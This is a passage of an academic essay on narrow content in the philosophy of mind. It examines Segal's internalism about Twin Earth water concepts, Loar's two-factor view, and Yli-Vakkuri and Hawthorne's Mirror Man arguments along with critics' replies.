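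His example is Sonia, who knows about English blackbirds. On a visit to Australia she sees brown birds that locals call "blackbirds". They are females of the same species, but she takes them for a different kind of bird. In Australia she agrees that blackbirds typically have brown feathers, and in England she denies it. To report her beliefs accurately, we might distinguish "Australian blackbirds" from English ones, or say "blackbirds" in an Australian accent. Often the difference doesn't matter, and we can say that Sonia and the rest of us believe that blackbird chicks are mottled, even if her belief is about what she thinks of as the Australian kind.

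This explains why we can loosely say that Alf has beliefs about arthritis, but not why the same report seems false of his twin. On Segal's view the twins have the same cognitive content, so their beliefs are equally similar to what the reporter's sentence expresses. He could say that the standards of similarity vary with each man's community, but then the truth of belief reports would depend partly on something wide. In a passage of the book that Buckley quotes, Segal says it is a mistake to take our tendency to treat the twins differently "too seriously". In *Keep Making Sense*, he admits that intuitions about Twin Earth reflect a strand of externalism in everyday psychology, which he thinks we can remove without damaging the rest. But if there is externalism to remove, everyday psychology is not entirely internalist as it stands.

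Segal also appeals to psychologists who study how concepts develop. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recommends their methods for tracking conceptual change and says that they recognize only narrow contents. Suppose a child says that a burning candle is alive and a tree is not. A psychologist would normally ask what the child means by "alive" rather than assume that she has a biologist's concept because she uses the same word. This fits Segal's case against strong consumerism. But such studies compare children who live in the same world, so they don't test whether duplicates in different worlds would share a concept. The evidence from other areas of psychology is disputed. Burge argued that David Marr's theory of vision does not satisfy internalist requirements, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Segal among the critics of this interpretation.

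Sawyer objects that if concepts vary as much as Segal thinks, there will be too few shared ones for psychology to study. She also thinks we would constantly need new words for these concepts, and that a science should not make do with imprecise words. Segal replies that we need new words only when small differences matter, and that they rarely do. Just as astronomers sometimes treat planets as spheres, psychologists can ignore small differences between concepts. The comparison is fair, although astronomers can measure how far a planet departs from a sphere, while Segal says he has no general method for deciding when two contents are the same.

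### Why not have two contents?

Loar could accept that kind concepts have a narrow cognitive content and still say that they have a wide one as well. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Segal doesn't think that his replies to Putnam and Burge refute such two-factor views, and he argues against them separately. He calls the approach an "unworkable compromise". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that internalists should never have conceded that ordinary content is wide. Having conceded it, they had to invent a special narrow content, such as a conceptual role, and then explain why it counted as content. If ordinary content is narrow, they don't have this problem. That is an advantage of radical internalism, but a two-factor theorist may think that keeping the judgements about Twin Earth is worth the extra trouble.

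A better argument is that wide content explains nothing in psychology. Segal makes an exception for concepts of particular individuals, which he thinks have both narrow and wide contents. His example is Lara, an archaeologist who reads about an ancient Egyptian priestess called Nefertoti and eventually finds her remains near Luxor. It would be surprising if the remains belonged to the person Lara had been thinking about only by accident. Her concept refers to Nefertoti because of a long chain of people who used the name.

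That history does not directly affect what Lara can do. If her papyrus had been a fake, and the forger had hit on the name by coincidence, she would still have found the remains with the help of other documents. But the practice of using a name usually leaves records, which give people what Segal calls a "cognitive grip" on the person named. Someone whose concept refers to Nefertoti is therefore more likely to learn about her and find her. Segal tentatively concludes that reference to individuals is worth a psychologist's attention.

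Segal thinks that concepts of natural kinds are different, but something similar seems to be true of them. A prospector whose concept refers to gold has probably seen samples or heard from people who have, which makes him more likely to find gold. If reference helps to explain Lara's success, it is not obvious why it shouldn't help to explain his. Segal could compare the prospector's concept with a name whose meaning comes from a description. Suppose we call whoever invented the magnifying glass "Zippy". The description then guides our search, and Segal thinks that the reference adds nothing to the explanation. But an externalist will not accept the comparison, because Putnam's point was that people can refer to gold or water without a description that distinguishes it from every other substance.

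Segal came closer to a two-factor view in *Keep Making Sense*. He calls it "one natural line" to say that concepts have both a reference and a content like Frege's sense. For *water*, the sense-like content could be narrow and the reference could be the local liquid. He doubts that this would work for concepts such as *witty* and *unusual*, which do not stand for natural kinds. He therefore suggests treating the reference of general concepts as just their actual extension, and using only the sense-like content to explain thought. The wide content that Loar assigns to *water* would then be only the set of things the concept is true of, and Segal would still have to say whether that set is the same for Oscar and Twin Oscar.

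## On Segal's view, what are the twins' water thoughts true of?

Whether the twins' concepts are true of the same set of things depends partly on where the twins live. If Earth and Twin Earth are in different possible worlds, even the concept *liquid* is true of different samples in each, because different samples exist there. But the twins can still share the condition that a thing must meet for the concept to be true of it, which is what Segal's thesis requires. Chalmers, in *Twin-Earthability and Internalism*, treats extensions similarly. He calls an utterance narrow if the corresponding utterance of any intrinsic duplicate would have the same extension, and he takes the extension of "yellow" to be the property of being yellow, not the class of yellow things. On this definition, "zero" is a good candidate for a narrow word, and "water" is his standard example of a word that isn't narrow,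 whereas Segal has to say that Oscar's "water" is narrow too.

Segal accepts this consequence in his book. In one of his examples, Zowie lives in the seventeenth century and has a diamond engagement ring. Her twin's ring has stones that look just like diamonds but are a kind of aluminium oxide. Segal holds that each woman's concept is true of both sorts of stone. If Zowie pointed to one of her twin's stones and called it a diamond, she would say something true in her idiolect, her personal version of English.

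### Four possible extensions

People who agree that the twins' concepts have the same extension could still disagree about what belongs to it. There are at least four candidates for what the water concept is true of:

- Anything watery: any liquid with the features by which Oscar recognises water, whatever it is made of.
- H2O and XYZ together: these two liquids and no others.
- Whatever turns out to fit: the kind or kinds that chemists will eventually find in the local samples.
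- Nothing determinate: no fact settles whether the concept is true of H2O, of XYZ or of both.

If the twins' water thoughts are true of whatever turns out to fit, Oscar's are true of H2O and his twin's are true of XYZ. The twins would then share only a rule for getting from surroundings to extensions, much as on Fodor's view, and the extensions themselves wouldn't be narrow, because they depend on what is in the local lakes. An answer of "nothing determinate" would be narrow, but then neither twin could ever think truly that his own glass contained water.

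If each twin is right about what is in his own glass, Oscar's concept is true of the H2O he drinks and Twin Oscar's is true of the XYZ he drinks. If the concepts are narrow and so have the same extension conditions, each must be true of both liquids. A third duplicate might live on a planet with another liquid that looked and tasted the same, and he should be right about his glass too. So the shared concept has to be true of any liquid that could have played the same part in a duplicate's life.

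Segal adopts the "anything watery" view but allows for borderline cases. He calls Oscar's concept "dwater", an invented word that he explains as roughly "waterlike substance". The concept is true of H2O and XYZ, and false of oil, alcohol, sugar, electricity and oxygen. One borderline case is heavy water (D2O), whose hydrogen atoms each have an extra neutron. Segal says that Oscar's concept is neither true nor false of it.

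He also calls it a "motley" concept, meaning one that is true of a motley. A motley is a collection of things made up of several natural kinds, or of some samples from each of several kinds. Trees, rocks, metals and fish are examples. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy confuses this idea with another when it says that motleys are narrow contents, which Segal regards as organic entities that can survive changes of extension. Segal's remark about organic entities comes from another chapter, where he explains how a person's concept can develop over time.

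### Do Segal's arguments support his answer?

Segal argues for motleys by attacking Putnam's account, on which "water" applies to whatever has the same underlying nature as the local samples. He objects that the samples belong to many kinds at once, and that nothing in the early use of a word determines which of those kinds it applies to.

Segal adapts a story from Joseph LaPorte in which scientists travel to another planet and find lakes of heavy water. It freezes and boils at slightly different temperatures from ordinary water and kills plants and animals from Earth. The travellers conclude it isn't water and name it "deutroxide". Scientists on Earth have already found the same substance and classified it as a variety of water. LaPorte thinks neither group is right or wrong.

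Another case comes from the philosopher Mark Wilson. People first used "Grant's zebra" for a zebra native to Kenya, and called a different subspecies, found in Rhodesia, "Chapman's zebra". The two turned out to interbreed near the Zambezi. If scientists had first studied the Rhodesian animals near the Zambezi, before anyone had named them, they would probably have said Grant's zebra had two subspecies. Segal concludes that "Grant's zebra" was originally neither true nor false of the Rhodesian animals.

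These cases are good evidence against Putnam's account, but they don't obviously support Segal's claim that Oscar's concept is true of XYZ. People who found XYZ early might have called it water, and people who found it after learning chemistry might have refused to. If that kind of contingency makes "Grant's zebra" neither true nor false of Chapman's zebras, it should make "water" in 1750 neither true nor false of XYZ.

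Segal could answer that people can observe differences between heavy water and ordinary water, whereas XYZ matches ordinary water in everything that Oscar could check. The requirement that the twins share an extension is a stronger reason to treat heavy water and XYZ differently. If XYZ were a borderline case for Oscar, it would also be one for his twin, who has drunk nothing else all his life. Segal's position is therefore coherent, but the histories of particular words don't establish it by themselves, and it relies on his earlier arguments for narrowness, including the one from empty concepts.

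### "All water contains hydrogen"

The shared extension has its most awkward consequence when both planets are in one universe. Nobody had identified hydrogen in 1750, so suppose the twins live a little later, when people on both planets know what hydrogen is but haven't analysed the liquid in their lakes. XYZ contains no hydrogen. Oscar and Twin Oscar each think that all water contains hydrogen, meaning all the water there is.

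On Putnam's view, Oscar is right, because all H2O contains hydrogen, and Twin Oscar is wrong, because no XYZ does. Loar could accept both verdicts and still give the twins a shared condition, because his realization conditions can concern each thinker's own situation. Segal's shared condition concerns only the liquid, and both thoughts are about the same universe, so on his view they are either both true or both false.

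| What the water concept is true of | Oscar's thought | Twin Oscar's thought |
|---|---|---|
| The local liquid only (Putnam) | True | False |
| Anything watery | False | False |
| H2O and XYZ together | False | False |
| Whatever turns out to fit | True | False |
| Nothing determinate | Not settled | Not settled |

Segal has to say that both thoughts are false, because XYZ is dwater and contains no hydrogen. The borderline cases don't change this, since one clear counterexample refutes a generalization, and Segal places XYZ clearly inside the extension.

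Segal might dismiss the case as impossible, since he claims only that duplicates who could exist under the laws of nature must share their contents. He mentions Thomas Kuhn's point that nothing with a structure very different from H2O could behave so much like water. But Segal himself supplies a replacement that breaks no laws. Yellow topaz and citrine look alike to the naked eye, although topaz contains aluminium and citrine, a form of quartz, doesn't. Suppose that one planet has only topaz and another only citrine, and that people on both call their stones "topaz". If duplicates on the two planets think that all topaz contains aluminium, Putnam would say that one is right and the other wrong, whereas Segal must again say that both are wrong.

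Europeans who believed that all swans were white were wrong because of black swans in Australia, which they had never seen. So it isn't strange in itself that a distant planet should make Oscar's thought about all the water in the universe false. A European who learned of the black swans would admit that he had been wrong. But if Oscar learned that the liquid on Earth is H2O and the liquid on Twin Earth is something else, he would probably say that he had been right about water all along. Segal has to say that Oscar would then be wrong about his own earlier thought.

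This problem arises only if something like XYZ exists. If our universe contains nothing else that is watery, then everything dwater was true of in 1750 contained hydrogen, and anyone who had thought that all water contained hydrogen would have been right. So Segal and Putnam largely agree about water in ordinary history, but they disagree about what would have been true if there had been other watery liquids.

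### Thoughts about "I", "that glass" and "the water around here"

Segal can agree with Putnam about the more modest thought that all the water *around here* contains hydrogen. If each twin thinks this, Oscar is right and Twin Oscar is wrong, because "here" refers to a different place for each of them. Segal allows this because his thesis, in the book as in *Keep Making Sense*, covers only non-singular concepts. Singular concepts, such as those people express with "I", "that glass" and "here", each stand for a particular person, thing, place or time.

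In his book, Segal explains what twins share in such cases with a story about three duplicates in three jungles. Each hears a rustling and thinks, "That snake could be dangerous." One has noticed a cobra, another has noticed a young python, and the third has heard only the wind. Segal thinks that all three thoughts have the same cognitive content, but the first is about the cobra, the second is about the python, and the third isn't about any animal. Following Burge's 1977 proposal, he compares the shared content to the logical formula "*x* is great", which is true or false only once *x* has a value. When a woman looking at the Chrysler Building thinks "that's great", the value is the building.

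The same applies to "I". If Peter and Paul each think "I am about to be attacked by a bear", each will roll up into a ball. If Peter instead thinks that *Paul* is about to be attacked, he will fetch the park warden. What Peter and Paul share when they think "I" explains why they act alike, but Peter's thought is true only if Peter is about to be attacked, and Paul's only if Paul is.

The philosopher John Searle had suggested a way to give such thoughts complete truth conditions. On his proposal, the thought about the snake is true if exactly one snake is causing this visual experience and that snake could be dangerous. Segal replies that someone thinking about a snake need not be thinking about his own experience, and may not even be able to.

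This seems right, but it means that the narrow content of a singular thought can't be true or false by itself. Segal had complained that Fodor and other two-factor theorists could offer only that sort of content for *water*, yet he accepts it here for singular thoughts. Many of Oscar's everyday thoughts are singular, such as the thought that he is thirsty or that the glass in front of him contains water. Segal's claim that the twins share complete truth conditions therefore covers only thoughts with no singular component. For singular thoughts, he can say that the twins share what general concepts such as *water* contribute to the truth conditions.

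An externalist could use this exception against Segal. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam held that "water" has an "unnoticed indexical component", because people learn the word from the liquid around them. If Oscar thinks of water as the same liquid as *this*, then his concept contains a singular element, and Segal has already allowed that such elements can make a thought's truth conditions wide. Segal must therefore deny that *water* contains a hidden "this". Burge, who mostly disagrees with Segal, supports him on this point in "Other Bodies" (1982), where he argues that "water" doesn't behave like "here" or "I". When Oscar travels, "here" comes to refer to a new place, but his word "water" keeps the same extension. This support is limited, because Burge's explanation is that the word is true of H2O wherever Oscar uses it.

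### What happens when chemists analyse water?

Segal doesn't think everybody's water concept is motley. He says that his own depends crucially on his belief that water is H2O, so that nothing else could count as water. On his view, a word becomes a natural-kind term when competent speakers accept a particular scientific classification and start to use the word accordingly. Its extension then changes, and may gain members, lose members or do both.

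It follows that the chemists did two things. They discovered that the watery liquid around them, which Oscar's concept was already true of, was H2O. They and others also came to treat being H2O as what makes something water, which gave them a concept with a different extension condition. Most people would describe only the discovery, since we don't usually think that chemists gave us a new concept when they told us what water is.

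Segal explains this by saying that we use the word "concept" in two ways. In one sense, a concept is something in a person's mind that can develop while remaining the same thing. Some psychologists hold that three-year-olds think of a belief as something like a copy of a real situation, and that this simplified concept develops into the adult one. We can describe this as one concept changing its content or as a new concept replacing an old one, and Segal thinks the choice is only terminological. In the same way, Oscar's concept of water could survive his chemistry lessons even though its content and extension changed.

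This explains why Oscar would feel that he had been thinking about water all along. It doesn't make his earlier thought about hydrogen true, because whether that thought was true depends on the concept he had at the time. Segal can say that Oscar misjudges his earlier thought because he reads his new concept back into it. People sometimes make this mistake, but Segal has to say that they make it whenever a scientific discovery changes the extension of a word.

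The new concept must be narrow too. If Segal had a duplicate on Twin Earth who also believed that water was H2O, the duplicate's concept would be true only of H2O, and he would be wrong about what came out of his taps. Segal defends a similar verdict about squares. Suppose a woman on Earth knows the definition of a square and has cut many square tiles, while somebody has tricked her duplicate into handling shapes that aren't square. It is natural to say that the duplicate still means *square* and is mistaken about the tiles. But if a definition fixes the extension of *water* in this way, the concepts *hydrogen* and *oxygen*, which are also concepts of natural kinds, must be narrow as well.

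### New words for other people's concepts

If Oscar's concept differs from ours, we misdescribe him when we say that he believes water is good for plants. Segal recommends saying that he believes *dwater* is good for plants. The new word goes into an ordinary that-clause and doesn't introduce a special kind of content. We need it only because our word "water" now expresses a different concept. Similarly, Segal uses "tharthritis" for the concept that Burge's patient Alf expresses with "arthritis". What that concept is true of depends on details of Alf's life that Burge didn't supply. "Tharthritis" might mean roughly what "rheumatism" means, or Alf might take tharthritis to be a particular hereditary disease of the immune system.

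New words of this kind are useful only if we can work out what they are true of. Segal says Oscar's concept applies because of relatively superficial features, but he doesn't think a list of features could give its content. He had argued against such lists with the example of tigers. People think of tigers as yellow-brown, striped and maneless, yet some tigers are albino, and we might find out that a trick of the light had deceived us about the colour of them all. If we can be wrong about superficial features in this way, it isn't clear which of them something needs in order to be dwater.

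Segal admits that he has no general procedure for answering such questions, and suggests that psychologists could begin by interviewing Oscar. If they asked him whether a liquid just like water but with a different inner structure would really be water, he might reply that chemists must decide. Putnam would take this as evidence that Oscar's concept was already tied to whatever the chemists would find, while Segal would take it to show that Oscar was ready to change his concept when they found it. The interview would be more useful for ruling out substances such as oil and alcohol than for deciding about XYZ.

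Segal replies that externalists have the same trouble, since neither samples nor experts settle the extension of every concept. He describes a man called Fred who divides his time between England and the United States and would accept correction about pies in either country. Pumpkin pie counts as a pie in one country's usage but not in the other's, and Fred has no more reason to defer to one group of experts than to the other. Yet he plainly has a single concept that he expresses with "pie". This shows that an externalist can't always appeal to experts. The example helps Segal less in Oscar's case, where Putnam has a definite answer that Segal asks us to reject.

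### Was the traveller who called XYZ "water" mistaken?

Suppose Oscar visits Twin Earth in 1750, is given a glass of XYZ and calls it water. Burge would say Oscar is wrong. He writes in "Other Bodies" that the twins "are in no sense duplicates in their thoughts" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy), and he thinks the way we ascribe attitudes to people reveals this. Segal must say that Oscar is right, just as he says Zowie would be right about her twin's stones.

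Names of gems provide some evidence that hidden structure doesn't always determine what a word is true of. Emeralds and aquamarines are the same mineral, beryl, but people call only the green stones emeralds. Diamonds and coal are both carbon. So a shared composition isn't enough to make a word apply. The word "jade" bears more directly on Oscar's glass, because it covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Segal quotes a 1911 encyclopedia, found by LaPorte, which said that mineralogists usually restricted the word to nephrite. If everyone had followed them, "jade" would have come to name a single natural kind.

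The example of jade does not refute Putnam, who had mentioned it himself. People used the word "jade" for samples of both minerals, so he can say that it covered both from the start. Oscar's samples, however, were all H2O, so to show that Oscar was right about XYZ, Segal needs a word whose samples all belong to one kind but which people would correctly apply to another.

Segal offers two stories of this sort. In the first, which he takes from Mark Wilson, aliens have long carried passengers between Earth and Twin Earth, and everyone calls the liquid on both planets "water". When chemists eventually find two kinds of molecule, they say that water comes in two varieties. In the second, doctors find patients on another planet with symptoms similar to those of ME (chronic fatigue syndrome) and say that they have ME too, before anyone discovers that a different virus causes the illness on each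 planet. Segal thinks it would be wrong to accuse the speakers in either story of a mistake.

The story about ME is the weaker of the two. Doctors identify the condition by its symptoms, so an externalist can say that its name was never meant to stand for a single underlying disease. In the story about the aliens, an externalist can say that the first travellers were mistaken, but that the meaning of "water" gradually changed as people kept applying it to XYZ. Segal replies that nobody involved would have noticed a change. Some of the travellers might even have suspected that the water on Twin Earth had a different nature and still have been happy to call it water.

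The suspicious travellers are good evidence for Segal. If they had been using "water" only for things with the same nature as the liquid at home, their suspicion should have made them hesitate to use the word. That nobody would notice a change of meaning is much weaker evidence, because Segal himself thinks that the extension of "water" changed unnoticed when people accepted that water was H2O. Most of them believed that they were just learning more about it. He concedes that intuitions conflict, because in Putnam's original story it seems that the word was true only of H2O even in 1750. So we can deny that Oscar made a mistake about the glass only if we accept that the chemists changed what "water" was true of.

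## Can any content with truth conditions be fully narrow?

Segal keeps narrow truth conditions for general thoughts by giving up Putnam's verdict that XYZ isn't water, whereas Loar keeps the verdict and lets psychological contents depend on a context. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne attack both strategies in *Narrow Content* (2018), arguing that every version of the narrow content thesis is either false or of no theoretical interest. Their main argument doesn't depend on any particular theory of what narrow contents are.

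### Contents, indices and inner profiles

Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne use "thought" to mean a token, a particular state or event in one person at one time. If Oscar and Twin Oscar each think that water is wet, there are two thoughts. A content assignment gives every possible thought exactly one content. In *Précis of narrow content* (2020), they explain that a content can be any entity that determines a function from indices to truth values. An index is whatever a content's truth is relative to. On the simplest view, an index is a possible world, so the content that snow is white is true at worlds where snow is white and false at the others. If truth is also relative to times, an index is a world paired with a time, and the content that it is raining can be true at noon and false an hour later.

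Each thought also has what they call a qualitative agential profile, or inner profile, which covers the thought's intrinsic qualities and its place in the thinker's whole inner life, past and future included. Byrne (2020), in *Comment on Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne, Narrow Content*, compares it to a brick's position in a house. If two houses are duplicates, the brick in the top left corner of one porch corresponds to the brick in the same corner of the other. The profile is "qualitative" in that it leaves out which particular things are involved. Being square is a qualitative property, but being square number 67 is not.

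A content assignment is narrow if thoughts with the same inner profile always receive the same content. Many assignments are narrow, including the uninteresting one that gives every thought the content that 2 + 2 = 4, so an internalist has to say what else a narrow assignment should do. The most important requirement here is truth-conditionality. An assignment is truth-conditional if the content it gives each thought, evaluated at that thought's own index, has the same truth value as the thought.

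### Why one index is not enough

Suppose an assignment is both narrow and truth-conditional. Let C(t) be the content it gives to a thought t, and let i(t) be the thought's index.

1. If thoughts s and t have the same inner profile, then C(s) = C(t), because the assignment is narrow.
2. A content has only one truth value at each index. So if i(s) = i(t) as well, C(s) at i(s) has the same truth value as C(t) at i(t).
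3. Those are the truth values of s and t themselves, because the assignment is truth-conditional.
4. So two thoughts with the same profile and the same index are both true or both false.

Two duplicate thoughts that share an index but differ in truth value would therefore refute the supposition. If indices are just worlds, Putnam's twins have such thoughts, provided that they live in the same possible world and Oscar's thought that all water contains hydrogen is true while his twin's is false. Twins in different possible worlds would not refute the supposition, because their thoughts would have different indices.

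An internalist can answer by making truth relative to a thinker as well as a world. The twins' shared content might be true relative to a thinker and a world if the liquid that the thinker calls "water" in that world contains hydrogen, which would make it true relative to Oscar and false relative to Twin Oscar. The centred worlds in the beaker example work the same way, and this approach also handles thoughts that different people express using "I" and "this bottle".

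Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne reply with a character called Loop Lady, who lives in a world of eternal recurrence. Her inner life repeats itself exactly every hundred years, but she switches between Earth and Twin Earth at the start of each cycle. In one cycle she truly thinks that water contains hydrogen, and in the next she has a duplicate thought that is false. The cycles must go on for ever in both directions, since otherwise the number of earlier cycles would distinguish the two thoughts' profiles. World and thinker are the same for both, so the internalist has to add a time. Sawyer, in *The Nature of Content*, sets out how the series continues:

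| Case | What the two thoughts share besides their profile | What the index then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar and Twin Oscar in one universe | World | Thinker |
| Loop Lady | World, thinker | Time |
| Time-travelling Loop Lady | World, thinker, time | The thinker's personal time |
| Mirror Man | World, thinker, both times | Location |
| Mirror Angel, who has no location | Everything above | The thought itself |

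### Mirror Man

Mirror Man is the most important of these characters. He is perfectly symmetrical about a plane, so whatever happens in one half of his brain also happens in the other. The philosopher Kit Fine stands on one side of him, and an indistinguishable waxwork of Fine on the other. Mirror Man thinks "That is human" with each half of his brain. One thought is true and the other is false, but they have the same inner profile and occur in the same thinker at the same moment.

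Adding locations would separate the two thoughts, but the problem would return for a symmetrical angel with no location. The internalist can instead put the thought itself into the index, a view that Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call thought relativism. No pair of thoughts can refute this view, because two thoughts never share an index. But it makes truth-conditionality too easy to satisfy. We could give every thought the same content, which is true at a thought and a world just in case that thought is true in that world. The belief that water is wet and the belief that Paris is in France would then have the same content, and the index would account for every difference between them.

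Some critics object to the description of Mirror Man. Jerzak asks what makes him one thinker rather than a pair of conjoined twins, and whether his halves work together at all. Stalnaker, whom Jerzak quotes, doubted that we can identify a belief apart from its content and then ask what content it has. If he is right, we can't start with two thoughts in two hemispheres and then assign contents to them.

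Jerzak also questions the assumption that left and right make no qualitative difference, which commits Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne to saying that a left glove and a right glove could be intrinsic duplicates. He compares the case to limonene, a molecule with two mirror-image forms. Suppose that oranges contained only one form and lemons only the other, and that the fruits differed in no other way. If orientation is not qualitative, whether something was a lemon would not depend on its qualitative inner nature alone, but a baker who wanted a lemon and was sold an orange could still complain about the fruit. If thoughts depended on something outside the thinker only in that way, externalists would have established little. This is a good point about how much Mirror Man could show. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne themselves allow that perfectly symmetrical thinkers may be impossible, but they say that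 the same conclusion holds for thinkers whose asymmetries make no psychological difference.

Byrne would drop thought tokens and ask whether properties of whole people, such as believing that snow is white, are intrinsic. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call this coarse narrowness and reject it using an example of two duplicate brains. Each brain has two beliefs, one in a red hemisphere and one in a blue hemisphere, with the contents p and q. Which belief has which content depends on whether there is a baboon within a mile. Each brain as a whole believes both p and q either way, so a test for coarse narrowness would not reveal this dependence on the surroundings. Byrne answers that if a surgeon removed the blue hemispheres, the brains would probably differ in what they believed, so the test would then reveal the dependence. In *Reply to Byrne* (2021), Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne maintain that a framework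 of thoughts suits internalists' usual aims better.

Byrne's proposal does not rescue internalism from Mirror Man, and he doesn't intend it to. Mirror Man has a true belief and a false one even if neither is an item in his brain, and without thought tokens the internalist has nothing left to add to the index. But Jackson and Stoljar (2021), in *Reflections on Mirror Man*, distinguish five ways to interpret the case and argue that it doesn't refute internalism on any of them.

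### Where compositionality comes in

The argument so far does not require compositionality, the principle that the content of a complex thought depends only on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne need it for a further argument about whether narrow content can explain what a thinker can know a priori (by reasoning alone).

Let K be Mirror Man's thought about Fine, and W his thought about the waxwork. K follows a priori from itself, but W does not follow a priori from K. Since a narrow assignment gives K and W the same content, their contents can't explain the difference. An internalist might try to explain only which single thoughts are a priori. Mirror Man can know "if K then K" by reasoning, but not "if K then W". These two conditional thoughts may have different inner profiles, because only one of them connects the two halves of his brain, so a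 narrow assignment could give them different contents. But compositionality rules this out, because the conditionals have the same structure and their parts have the same contents.

This matters for Loar and Segal because both rely on Frege's constraint. Mirror Man could rationally accept K and reject W if he suspected that one of the figures was made of wax. He would then no longer be symmetrical, but the constraint concerns what would be rational. It therefore implies that K and W differ in content, whereas narrowness implies that they don't. Segal can reply that accepting something of one object and rejecting it of another is not accepting and rejecting the same thing. But if there were no waxwork and Mirror Man saw Fine himself on both sides in mirrors, even the object would be the same, and he might still reasonably wonder whether both figures were human.

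An internalist could say the difference lies in how thoughts are connected rather than in their contents. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne illustrate this with four duplicate spheres at the corners of a square. A is joined only to B, and C only to D. Every sphere has the same profile, since each is joined to exactly one other, but A is joined to B and not to C. Similarly, two parts of a thought might be linked inside the thinker although neither is linked to its mirror image. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne think such relations explain the felt security of thoughts like "Dave = Dave" better than matching narrow contents do, though they have reservations about this account too. Loar could welcome the account, because a conceptual role consists largely of connections between thoughts. But then what he and Segal want from Frege's constraint would come partly from relations between thoughts, so the constraint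 would no longer be a test for content alone.

### Which premise would Segal reject?

Segal would deny that the twins' thoughts about hydrogen differ in truth value. On his view both are false, since XYZ is watery and contains no hydrogen. So neither the twins nor Loop Lady gives him a reason to index the truth of general thoughts to anything but worlds. Simchen (2022), in *Narrow Content and Parameter Proliferation*, argues that internalists will resist the whole argument in this way. The reply is consistent only if Oscar would be wrong to insist later that his thought had been true.

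According to Sawyer, Segal's view also implies that the truth of a general thought isn't relative to anything, not even a possible world, because intrinsic properties determine content, and content determines extension and so truth value. She isn't sure that Segal recognises this consequence, and he should avoid it. Suppose Oscar thinks that all swans are white and has an exact duplicate in a possible world where there were never any black swans. Oscar's thought is false and his duplicate's is true. If intrinsic properties alone settled truth value, the two thoughts would have the same truth value. Segal can avoid this result because his thesis requires only that content fix the condition for belonging to the extension. The world can settle which things meet that condition.

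Byrne explains why this kind of relativity is harmless. To say that a content is true at a world is just to say that it would have been true if things had been as they are at that world. Segal can accept this and still hold that thoughts are simply true or false.

Singular thoughts are harder for Segal. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call the view that ordinary belief reports attribute narrow content "sectarian internalism", and they count Segal among its supporters. In their first objection, which doesn't depend on chemistry, Juhani is hungry and believes that Juhani is hungry. His duplicate in a distant place doesn't believe that Juhani is hungry, so the report of Juhani's belief seems to attribute a content that the two men don't share.

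Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne consider a defence based on David Kaplan's theory of belief reports. Perhaps "Juhani believes that Juhani is hungry" means that he believes some content which, for him, represents that Juhani is hungry. His duplicate could believe the same content, but for the duplicate it would represent something else. They call this defence rather desperate and reach a largely negative verdict. If it were applied to every concept that differs between twins, including *water*, Segal would also have to give up his claim that content determines extension, as Sawyer points out.

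Segal doesn't need to go so far, because his thesis exempts singular concepts. As with the thoughts about "that snake", he would say that Mirror Man applies the same incomplete formula, "*x* is human", to Fine and to the waxwork. So Segal rejects the verdict about truth values for general thoughts, and denies that the narrow content of singular thoughts has truth conditions.

### Do thoughts about "this" and "that" matter?

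Sawyer defends this treatment of singular thoughts, although she agrees with Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne that no theoretically significant content is narrow. In her example, which follows Burge's notation, Alfred points at a zebra called Zed and thinks "That is a zebra." In another situation he points at Dez, a cleverly disguised donkey, and has a corresponding thought. The first thought is true and the second is false, but Alfred represents both animals in the same way, through a content that is true of Zed and false of Dez. Burge remarked that the difference in such cases shows "nothing very interesting about mental states", and Sawyer thinks the same is true of many of the book's examples.

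She adds that the series of cases can't get as far as Mirror Man without names or words like "that", but this is less clear. Suppose one half of Mirror Man has encountered only H2O and the other half only XYZ, and both halves think that all water contains hydrogen. If he can have two separate water concepts, an externalist will say that one thought is true and the other is false. Segal would deny this, as he does for the twins, but Loar accepts Putnam's verdicts and would have to take the case seriously.

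Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2020), in *Indexicality, de re belief, and narrow content*, concede that the distinction between indexical thoughts and others plays no prominent part in their book, but reply that it is not a promising basis for a theory of narrow content. Sawyer is right that the case of Alfred's two animals doesn't show whether the concept *zebra* is narrow. But a content that is merely true of one animal and false of another doesn't have a complete truth condition. Her reply defends a narrow component of singular thoughts, but it doesn't settle whether the thoughts themselves have narrow truth conditions.

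### Which premise would Loar reject?

Loar agrees that the ordinary contents of the twins' thoughts differ in truth value. He is what Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne call an ecumenical internalist, who allows that belief reports attribute wide contents and looks for narrow content elsewhere. His realization conditions already varied with context, so the first steps of the argument add nothing to what he had said, but Mirror Man is a new problem for him.

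If realization conditions are diagonals, as Stalnaker suggested, they satisfy truth-conditionality by construction. A context that marks only a person and a time can't distinguish K from W. Loar could naturally mark the thought as well, since the diagonal depends on whether a particular thought would be true in each context. But if contexts may mark any thought, the diagonal becomes the trivial content that thought relativism allows, which is true whenever the thought is true. To give thoughts about water and thoughts about dogs different contents, he has to restrict the contexts to those that mark thoughts that conceive of things in a certain way. Block and Stalnaker had already raised this difficulty about what must stay the same across contexts, and Loar can use thought relativism to answer Mirror Man only if he can solve it.

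Loar's second option is to reject truth-conditionality. Pitt's story about Paul and the supposed amphibian showed that a realization condition may fail where the ordinary content is true, and this could also happen to Mirror Man. In the 2003 paper, Loar rejected truth-conditionality outright for thoughts about the outside world. On that view, K and W are like his thoughts about real and hallucinated lemons, which are directed in the same way whatever they refer to.

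Paul Pietroski used a related strategy, trying to make room for an interesting kind of narrow content by giving up the principle that content determines extension. Yli-Vakkuri and Hawthorne (2021) argue in *Reply to Pietroski* that this does not escape Mirror Man. The argument from a priori connections supports them because it does not involve extensions. Even on Loar's later view, shared directedness could not explain why K follows from K while W does not. Loar would have to appeal to conceptual role to explain that.

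### Is truth-conditionality the right test?

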